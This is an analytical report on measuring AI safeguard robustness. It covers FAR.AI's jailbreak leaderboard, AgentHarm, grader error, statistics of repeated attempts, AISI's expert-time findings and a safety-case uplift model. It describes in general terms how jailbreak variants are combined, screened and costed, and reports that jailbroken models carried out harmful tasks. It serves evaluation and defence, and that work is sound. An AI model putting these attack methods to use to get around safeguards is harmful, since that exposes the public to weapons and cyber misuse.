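Claude's result suggests that the suite also needs harmless requests. With only harmful requests, testers can't distinguish a model with precise safeguards from one that blocks a whole subject, so a company could get a perfect score by refusing every question about bacteria. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial requests written by experts, pairs each request with a harmless one. It gives each model one score for harmful answers and another for needless refusals.

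### Combining requests with attacks

FAR.AI assembled its attacks from 67 building blocks. It adapted most of them from research papers, public code and online forums, and developed a few itself. It avoided copying published prompts word for word because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. The blocks can form more than 10⁸ combinations, which FAR.AI calls variants, and trying all of them on 360 requests would take at least 36 billion attempts per model.

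FAR.AI tested 1,500 variants. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Both sets drew evenly on the 23 blocks that can carry a harmful request by themselves, which kept the red-teamer from choosing 500 versions of one favourite attack.

Even so, many variants share most of their blocks, so ten successful ones may exploit a single weakness. To correct for this when it estimates costs, FAR.AI measures the overlap between two variants u and v, written ρᵤᵥ. The overlap is the number of blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the two together, leaving out blocks that every variant contains. The effective number of distinct successes is then

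N = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σ wᵤwᵥρᵤᵥ

The sum in the denominator covers all pairs, including each variant paired with itself (an overlap of 1). The weight w is the probability that a variant passes both an initial screening and a longer confirmation test. For ten variants with equal weights and an overlap of 0.6 between every two, N = 100 / (10 + 90 × 0.6), or about 1.6. These ten jailbreaks provide about as much variety as one or two unrelated ones.

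### Running the suite in stages

Running 1,500 variants on 360 requests against four models would take 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI reduced the number by testing in three stages and dropping weak variants early. It made the decision separately for each model and domain:

1. It tried every variant on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
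3. It tried the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain and called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54.

The final threshold requires success on both sets of requests. A variant that succeeds on all 36 DeepHarm requests in a domain must still succeed on 18 of the 36 Propensity requests.

The first stage takes 240,000 attempts, one-ninth of the full number, and loses few good attacks. A variant with a 75% chance of success on each request, independently of the other requests, passes the first stage about 97% of the time. A variant with a 30% chance passes about 19% of the time, and if it does, it has only a 3% chance of passing the second stage.

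Testers must also choose the models' settings, which can change the result considerably. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. FAR.AI ran Gemini and Grok at their highest reasoning level but used a medium level for Claude and GPT in the first stage. According to Timm and colleagues, more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting probably made Claude and GPT easier to attack.

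Companies can also change their safeguards during a test. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from day to day. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July, so the leaderboard compares safeguards from different weeks. Testers could check for such changes by rerunning part of the suite on every model on the same day.

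### Grading the answers

The simplest way to grade an answer is to look for refusal phrases, but these don't reliably show whether the model helped. A model may apologise and then provide the whole procedure, or promise to help and then give only safety advice. The attack may also distort the request so much that the model gives a harmful answer to a different question.

FAR.AI used three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One scored how fully the answer complied, another how relevant it was to the original request, and the third how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. An answer had to score at least 0.75 out of 1 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for content. The content threshold was lower because the checklists included more than any single answer needed.

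To measure the automated graders' errors, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. None took part as a subject-matter specialist. A second person labelled one-fifth of the answers, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The automated verdict differed from the human label on 84 answers. Reviewers labelled those again without seeing either verdict, and their new labels matched the automated verdict on 18.

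After that review, the graders agreed with the human labels on 89% of the answers:

| Domain | Failures that the graders counted as successes | Successes that the graders missed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0% | 33.3% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% |
| Cyber | 0% | 11.4% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% |
| All domains | 2.3% | 23.6% |

The graders rarely reported a jailbreak that hadn't happened, but they missed nearly a quarter of the real ones. The true error rates may be higher, because the reviewers rechecked only disagreements, which could lower the measured error but not raise it.

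The graders' measured miss rate also depends on which answers are checked. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, FAR.AI deliberately sampled about equal numbers of answers that the graders had accepted and rejected. Its figures imply that 58 of the 206 rejected answers, or 28%, were real jailbreaks. If rejected answers were much more common in the full test, as seems likely, the graders missed more than 23.6% of all successes.

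Missed successes matter especially when a suite has a pass mark. Suppose the graders miss 23.6% of successes and wrongly accept 2.3% of failures for every attack. An attack that works on 90% of requests would score (0.90 × 0.764) + (0.10 × 0.023) = 0.69, so FAR.AI would not count it as universal. In biology, where the graders missed a third of successes, even an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%.

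FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The graders may be part of the reason, but they can't be all of it, since the expert-guided variants produced ten such jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The graders presumably miss fewer of the answers that the strongest attacks produce. Filters are another likely reason, because for all four models they blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer.

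Grader error is less likely to explain the zeros that Claude and GPT scored. Reviewers checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after the second round of labelling, found no jailbreak that the graders had missed. But the sample didn't include the newer Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Answers that comply but are wrong

An answer can pass all three of FAR.AI's graders and still be useless, because none of them checks whether it is correct. Testers can compare it with an answer from a helpful-only version of the model to see whether the model could have done better, if a specialist grades both.

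If the helpful-only version and the attacked version both answer badly, the request provides no information about the model's safeguards. Otherwise, the grades give a finer measure than pass or fail. If the helpful-only version scores 80 points and the attacked version scores 20, the attacker has obtained about a quarter of the help the model could give.

FAR.AI's nearest equivalent was the jailbroken DeepSeek model. FAR.AI collected ten of the model's answers to each request, discarded those that didn't comply, and turned the harmful information in the rest into the checklist for grading.

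DeepSeek is a poor substitute for a helpful-only version of the tested model. If its answers are correct, anyone who can remove a downloadable model's refusals can already get the information, so jailbreaking Grok may add little. If its answers are wrong, responses earn points on the checklist for repeating the errors. A better model might also lose points for giving a correct answer that uses a different method. A government with access to helpful-only versions and weapons specialists can avoid most of these problems.

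Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither accuracy nor uplift. They cite research suggesting that jailbreaks degrade answers less in more capable models, and argue that the differences between models are too large for this effect to explain. That is a good defence of the ranking, but it doesn't show how much a terrorist would gain from any of the answers.

### What FAR.AI found

FAR.AI counted a variant as universal if it reached the 75% threshold in at least one of the five domains.

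| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

There were half as many expert-guided variants as random ones, so the raw counts understate the benefit of expertise. Against Grok, 77% of the expert-guided variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, about a twelvefold increase. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%, about a twenty-sixfold increase. The expertise came from one person, and another red-teamer might have done better or worse.

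Random search was much better at showing where a model was weak. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, the average success rates of random and expert-guided variants had a rank correlation of 0.93. A government with little time could therefore use random variants to decide which domains its experts should examine, but not to estimate how often those experts would succeed.

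The figures depend heavily on how cost is defined. The $58 and $278 are averages, FAR.AI's spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker may need only one. FAR.AI also estimated the cost of testing variants in random order until the first universal jailbreak, with a correction for near-duplicates. For Grok, this estimate ranges from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber, among the four domains where random search found a universal jailbreak. Yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with an average of $24, the lowest of the four.

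Both measures count only the fees for using the model, not labour or any accounts lost to bans, and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. For Claude and GPT, FAR.AI's figure of about $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not the price of a jailbreak anyone found.

FAR.AI somewhat overstates its results in its publicity. The launch post says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested, but FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, but those totals add the random and expert-guided counts without correcting for overlap. The same press release says that Claude and GPT "did not fail once", although GPT answered one cyber request that used no attack.

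### What a pass does not show

FAR.AI used the suite to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks works reliably against its model in any of the five domains. Other companies have already described publicly and put into use the defences that the standard relies on, so a developer that fails has little excuse. FAR.AI says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure.

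The biggest omission is adaptive attacks. Some of FAR.AI's variants include a follow-up message, but the testers wrote it in advance and sent it regardless of the model's answer. Timm and colleagues say that repeatedly querying a live model to refine an attack is practical for a handful of prompts but not for so many variants and requests. They say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

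Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models show how much a fixed suite can miss. The company compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase or escalate after a refusal. According to Help Net Security, the attack success rate was higher in conversations than on single prompts, rising from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Claude models, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively poorly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, at about 8%.

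Cisco (2026) recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. More than half of the models had a gap at least that large. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it benefits if buyers distrust the usual benchmarks, but the change in ranking is hard to dismiss.

AISI has broken every system it tested, which is another reason for caution about results showing zero successful attacks. However, Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI tested older models, but FAR.AI's results don't rule out a similar search succeeding against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

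Once a model scores zero, the suite also can't detect further improvement. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both could score zero on FAR.AI's suite, which would leave the claim untested. For the best-protected models, a suite like this is most useful as a quick check that a new version isn't less robust than the last.

### AgentHarm and what followed it

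FAR.AI's test covers only conversations. An earlier suite, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools such as email and web search. Researchers at AISI and Gray Swan led its development. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime.

The researchers tried having language models write the tasks but found the results poor and unrealistic, so people wrote and reviewed all the tasks. The tools are imitations with no effect outside the test, which makes the tasks safe to run but easier than real crimes.

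Most of the grading follows fixed rules that people wrote for each task, such as whether the agent sent a message to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is convincing. The rules have to cover content as well as actions because GPT-4o sometimes used the right tool for the opposite purpose. For example, it posted a message discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it. A grader that checked only whether the agent had posted something would have counted this as a success.

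Each harmful task also has a harmless version on the same topic, which can partly replace a helpful-only model. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions, so the jailbreak had hardly reduced its ability. For GPT-4o, the scores were 84.2% and 89.9%. The comparison works only if the harmful and harmless versions are equally difficult.

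The main results are now dated. With no jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and scored 82.2%. One simple jailbreak raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 13.5% to 68.7%. These scores include partial credit, so an agent that did half of every task and finished none could score 50%. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) incorrectly describes GPT-4o's score of about 48% as the share of tasks it completed.

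AgentHarm also shows how duplicates can inflate the size of a suite. It has 110 tasks, each written in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint, for a total of 440. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses 176 AgentHarm cases that come from 44 scenarios. If a model responds the same way to all four versions of each scenario, the test has only 44 independent results. For a score near 50%, the standard error is then 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 if all 176 results were independent.

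No single benchmark has replaced AgentHarm. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) still uses 101 of AgentHarm's pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, alongside newer tests of computer use and household robots. *ASTRA* (2025) describes SafeArena, which has 250 harmful tasks for agents that use websites. *ANCHOR* (2026) criticises earlier suites for prescribing the sequence of tools, keeping tasks short or inventing harms, and takes its own tasks from legal cases.

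Gray Swan has since launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

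## Measuring attacker effort and turning it into a decision

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol with its fixed suite. But according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's own report by the security vendor Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. The results are compatible because a fixed suite stops after a set number of attempts, while experts can keep revising an attack until it works. A release decision therefore depends on how much effort a successful attack takes and whether the relevant attackers would make that effort.

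### Success rates and repeated attempts

The attack success rate counts attempts, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack succeeds with probability p = 2% on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k = 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Two testers could therefore report 2% and 64% for the same model and attack.

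The formula can also be badly wrong. Suppose a model always answers two particular requests out of every 100 and never answers the other 98. The success rate per attempt is still 2%, but after 50 attempts at each request the attacker has answers to only 2% of them. Most models probably fall between these extremes. If half the requests have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half have none, 50 attempts at each unlock about 44% of all the requests. CAISI's hijacking attacks were a mixed case. Their success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25, while the formula would give almost 100%.

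If repeated attempts at each request are independent, the formula gives the highest success rate possible for a given average. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that rate. Testers should therefore try each request many times and publish how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, instead of calculating it from a single average.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes this approach in its jailbreak test, which reports the model's worst-case results for attackers with different budgets. The test leaves out the filters that protect the public product. OpenAI warns that results vary more at high budgets, because both the model and the grader then have to withstand every attempt. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts at random, it will record at least one success on 64% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if the model never helped. Evaluators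 therefore have to check the recorded successes by hand before relying on a best-of-50 figure.

### When no attempt succeeds

If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A tester who draws 1,000 attempts at random and sees no successes can therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate.

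An attack success rate of 0.3% would still produce 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Franco (2026) recorded 702 confirmed harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 in automated tests, although the model's worst-case attack success rate was only 6.1%.

The upper limit also applies only to the pool of attacks and requests from which the tester sampled. If someone invents an attack next week that works every time, the 0.3% limit will still be correct for the old pool, but it can't be used to predict the new attack's success rate, because the tester couldn't have sampled an attack that didn't exist. Even for the old pool, the real limit is higher than 0.3% if the 1,000 attempts were 50 slight variations on each of 20 requests, because those attempts aren't independent.

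### Comparing success rates between studies

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together justify comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

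Their main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival against the same Llama 2 model. The study's researchers collected 392 answers to each request with their own method and had a scoring model pick the most promising one, but they collected only one answer per request with the rival. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the extra attempts alone could explain the new method's higher success rate.

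Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a different set of requests on a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, collecting 50 answers to each. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. A suite that allows many attempts with a jailbreak should allow the same number without one, or it will count the effect of repetition as an effect of the jailbreak.

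The second condition often fails because of the grader. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of successes recognised × α) + (share of failures wrongly accepted × (1 − α))

In one of the paper's examples, attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the grader recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures on the first system, but recognises 90% and wrongly accepts 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, even though only the grading differs.

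Testers who know both error rates can reverse the calculation. For the first system, (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) gives the true rate of 0.5. But they need hand-labelled answers from each system, not just the grader's overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two graders frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful help, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

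Poorly chosen requests can also make a success rate misleading. One study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities and presented them as evidence that jailbreaks could defeat OpenAI's ban on such use. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found only one where answering would clearly violate the policy.

Their remedy is to write down, before measuring, what counts as success, which population the requests represent and what the attacker may do. Much of this overlaps with a threat actor profile. The remedy does not make old results comparable, because researchers rarely keep records detailed enough to recalculate them. Anyone comparing a CAISI success rate with an AISI one should first check that the number of attempts, the requests and the grading rules match.

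### AISI's measurements of expert time

Testers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. That time can keep rising after the success rate of a fixed attack suite has fallen to zero, and a minister can understand it without statistical training. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI counts a universal jailbreak as strong if the forbidden information it extracts is almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

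The report and a talk by Davies, whose team at AISI runs these tests, give three comparisons:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of harm | About 10 minutes for other harmful content | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

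In the first comparison, jailbreaking the later model took roughly 40 times as long. The expert found and applied an already public weakness on the earlier model but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the later one. AISI attributes such progress to added layers of protection, such as new training methods and real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

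The second comparison shows that the progress is narrow. A company may build a filter that covers only biology, which won't block an expert who asks the same model for other harmful content. Even within a defended category, AISI found requests that some models answered without a jailbreak.

Open-weight models have improved much less. The summary published with Davies's talk says they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. AISI's report is more qualified. It found that attacks on open-weight models took about as long as attacks on the less well-defended closed models.

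AISI found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its robustness to attack. It used data from a public competition on attacking AI agents, which it ran with Gray Swan, and compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on the model succeeded. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The data cover success rates in a competition, so they do not show how capability affects the expert hours an attack takes. Still, they fit AISI's view that robustness comes mostly from the work a company puts into it. A more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands inputs that a weaker filter does not.

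Comparable figures for 2026 are harder to find. UK AISI's list of publications showed no second Trends Report by late October 2026. The New York Times reported in May that UK AISI's team needed six hours to get hacking advice from a new ChatGPT model. That figure is not clearly comparable with the seven hours for biology, because the two concern different models and harms, and the newspaper did not say whether the team's attack was universal.

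### What an hour of expert time measures

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that it depends on what the testers already know. The ten minutes in the first comparison measured how long an expert took to find and use a public attack, while the seven hours measured how long it took to invent a new one. If AISI tested the later model again today, its experts could start with the jailbreak they invented, and the time might drop to minutes even if the company had changed nothing. Testers should report which attacks they knew at the start and whether they began with those or from scratch.

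AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice who finds a finished attack online needs hardly any time to use it. Davies says his team has built more sophisticated attacks whenever developers have made progress. If the testers improve along with the safeguards, the trend in hours understates how much the safeguards improved.

AISI gives only one time for each model, ten minutes for the first and seven hours for the second, so the ratio of 42 is very uncertain. If a search were equally likely to succeed in every minute, and the two models were equally secure, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one comparison out of 43. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 150. The better evidence of progress is that the second model required a new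 attack, while a public one was enough for the first. Having several testers work separately on each model would give a range of times instead of a single figure.

If a tester gives up after 20 hours without finding a successful attack, the result is "more than 20 hours". An analyst who enters it as 20 when calculating an average will underestimate the effort needed to break the model, and the error will be largest for the best-protected models. The number of testers also matters, since five experts who succeed after working together for seven hours have spent 35 hours of labour.

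Automation makes the unit even harder to interpret. With an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, like AISI's, an expert may take an hour to set up a search and leave a computer to finish it overnight. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. Test reports should therefore list human hours, computing and the number of requests sent to the model separately, because an attacker may have plenty of one and little of another.

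### Money and alerts

Testers can express labour, computing and accounts as a single sum of money and compare it with an attacker's budget, but the sum is only as accurate as the list of costs it includes. FAR.AI's leaderboard, whose costs differed by "over a hundredfold" between models, counted only the fees for using each model. If a company halved its prices, its model would become half as expensive to attack on this measure, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

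Finding a jailbreak can also take far more effort than getting one. The first attacker may need months of work, after which others can copy the result for free. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the fictional developer monitors the black market and buys any jailbreak whose price falls to a level that a novice might pay. For attackers who don't search for jailbreaks themselves, this market price is a better measure than the effort of finding one.

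Alerts measure the risk of getting caught, which hours and dollars don't. An attack that takes three hours and triggers 200 alerts may be less useful to a criminal than one that takes ten hours and triggers none. But a company can double the number of alerts by making its monitor more sensitive, and many of the extra alerts may come from harmless users such as students and nurses. To interpret the count, testers need to know how many alerts lead to a ban and how often harmless users trigger that many.

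### From effort to risk

Seven hours would put off most casual users. For someone who plans to work full time for three months on a weapon, it is a little over 1% of the project. UK AISI argues that safeguard measurements can guide decisions about release only if somebody sets thresholds for them. The example safety case, which it wrote with researchers at Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, shows one way to connect the two. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

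The fictional developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards on, adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 each who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer measures their difficulties in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the path to the harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers to the requests in any order they like. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards.
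3. The developer plots, for each red-teamer, the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. It does not ban anyone, but it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals.
4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attacks.

A separate team tries to get new accounts to estimate how much time a ban should add, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team can't use. This converts alerts into hours, so they can be combined with the other hours of attacker effort.

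The developer then puts the result into an uplift model, which calculates expected annual harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The developer uses one version of p for a world without the assistant (p_none), one for the assistant with no safeguards (p_pre) and one for the assistant with safeguards (p_post). The uplift is

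U = R_post − R_none

(The paper prints p_pre in its equation for R_none, but its own definitions require p_none, so this is presumably a misprint.)

The red team's results come in through the last equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with an unprotected model makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take r/Q. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time E(r). In the equation, safeguards therefore only cause delay. Attackers who get r answers are as likely to succeed as they would be with an unprotected model, but they get the answers later, and some give up before then.

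The red team supplies only one of the seven inputs, E. Capability tests help experts estimate p_pre and Q. The other four (a, D, f and p_none) depend on the judgement of threat experts.

### One run of the model

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 20 attempts per year, each success causes $1 billion in damage on average, and the assistant may add at most $100 million in expected damage per year. Without safeguards, a novice's chance of success is zero for the first half-month, 1% after one month, 2% after two, 4% after three and 10% after six, and it rises linearly between those points.

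A novice using the unprotected model would make 100 requests a month. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds two months for every 100 requests, including the time lost to bans. The same 100 requests therefore take three months, so a novice who works for three months with safeguards in place has the same chance of success as one who works for one month without them.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
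|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 35% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 6 months | 15% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.185% | 3.4% | 0.65% |

Multiplying each average by 20 attempts and $1 billion gives expected annual damage of $37 million without the assistant, $680 million with the unprotected version and $130 million with safeguards. The uplift is $130 million − $37 million = $93 million, just under the limit, so the developer may release the model.

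Small changes to the inputs reverse that decision:

| Change to the example | Added expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | $93 million |
| Twice as many attempts | $186 million |
| Evading safeguards takes half as long | $188 million |
| One month to find a universal jailbreak, then no further delay | $343 million |
| Safeguards stop working | $643 million |

### Where the model is fragile

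With a handful of red-teamers, an estimate of evasion time could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to turn a pass into a clear failure. It also matters whether the delay recurs. In the original example, the attacker loses extra time on every request, but a universal jailbreak only has to be found once. Even if finding it takes a month, as the table assumes, which is about 25 times as long as AISI's expert needed, the added risk more than triples. The fictional developer tries to prevent this by updating its models every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has discovered, which would force attackers to keep searching. A developer that patches more slowly can't assume that the delay will recur.

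The number of attempts and the damage from each are even less certain, because hardly anyone has data on them. Both cancel out when the developer calculates the share of the added risk that its safeguards remove. In the example, that share is about 86% whether there are 20 attempts a year or 200. A government could be more confident using the share to compare two sets of safeguards on the same model than using the dollar figure to approve a release.

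The delay equation also has a flaw that favours the developer. If the safeguards took ten times as long to evade, the chance of success with the assistant would fall to zero in all three rows. The uplift would be minus $37 million, implying that the world is safer with the assistant than without it. This happens because the model assumes that novices keep trying to evade the safeguards when they could give up on the assistant and use a library. Taking the larger of p_none and p_post at each point in time would fix this.

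*An Example Safety Case* admits that some of its assumptions are false but argues that developers can choose assumptions that overstate the risk. It assumes, for example, that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that attempts are independent. The second assumption is doubtful because a jailbreak that one attacker publishes helps all the others.

The paper examines that possibility by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the chosen settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that can respond within one month has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. This result depends on attackers needing months to finish, and the paper leaves open what to do about harms that take only a few days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt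 or when they start. News of a working jailbreak could plausibly change both, and risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

Other choices raise the estimate. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, and they learn the score of each answer they submit, whereas a real novice might waste weeks on a wrong one. The paper warns that too much of this caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no benefit. It calls its own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

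In the paper, the threshold comes from outside the model: the developer sets it by turning the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers. A company that wants to launch could choose a lenient one. A government body that receives only the verdict can't tell whether the estimate was $93 million or $9 million, or whether the limit should have been $50 million. It should ask for the inputs and rerun the calculation with its own.

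## Standard suites compared with red-teaming inside AI laboratories

To rerun a developer's risk calculation, a government needs evidence of how hard the safeguards are to beat, and much of that evidence comes from the developer's own red team. That team can start long before a model is released and can ask colleagues to change the safeguards between attacks. Its job is to find weaknesses in time to fix them, so it has little reason to run the same attacks as a rival company's team.

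### How companies attack their own models

The large American companies publish some of their red-teaming results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. The attackers in those tests are usually a mix of employees, contracted experts, members of the public competing for prizes, and software.

A laboratory's employees know the most about its system, but they may share the blind spots of the people who built it. Google's model cards from 2025 describe red-teaming by specialists outside the team developing the model. Google also withholds some test prompts from the developers and gives them only general findings, so that they cannot train the model on those prompts.

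Contracted experts know things that AI engineers don't, such as which step of a laboratory protocol usually goes wrong. OpenAI put more than 5,000 hours into three campaigns against its biological safeguards in 2025. This was over eight times the 600 hours of the five-person red team in the earlier example, but only about a third of the 15,600 hours available to the funded group that team was imitating. The total also doesn't show how long each person worked, which matters because ten people working 500 hours each could develop attacks that 500 people working ten hours each would never reach.

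Prize competitions attract people a company would not have thought to hire. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge with a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic had already run two such tests of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But that version of the filters blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic loosened it and opened a public challenge in February 2025, and within about a week a participant had found a universal jailbreak. Because the filters changed between the two tests, a result like "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" should always come with the version tested and its rate of needless refusals.

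Laboratories use software for the repetitive work of red-teaming. OpenAI's automated search against GPT-5.6 in 2026 was an extreme case that used 700,000 hours of computing. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a more routine arrangement, in which a set of adaptive attacks runs continuously against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini.

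Companies seldom publish the attacks themselves, and they differ in what else they disclose. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, for instance, gives success rates for attackers with different budgets. Many developers publish nothing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found safety results tied to a specific model for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Results for nine of the 31 were available by launch. The companies may have run private tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

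### Why two companies' results don't line up

A company's red team usually judges a model's answers by that company's policy. Suppose one company forbids all instructions for making a toxic industrial chemical, and another allows them because chemical engineers need them. Only the first company's red team would count an answer containing those instructions as a successful jailbreak.

The policies also leave the acceptable level of risk vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several companies defined risk relative to their competitors,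 so a company's standard could fall if a rival released a less safe model. Total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may well test more carefully than its policy requires.

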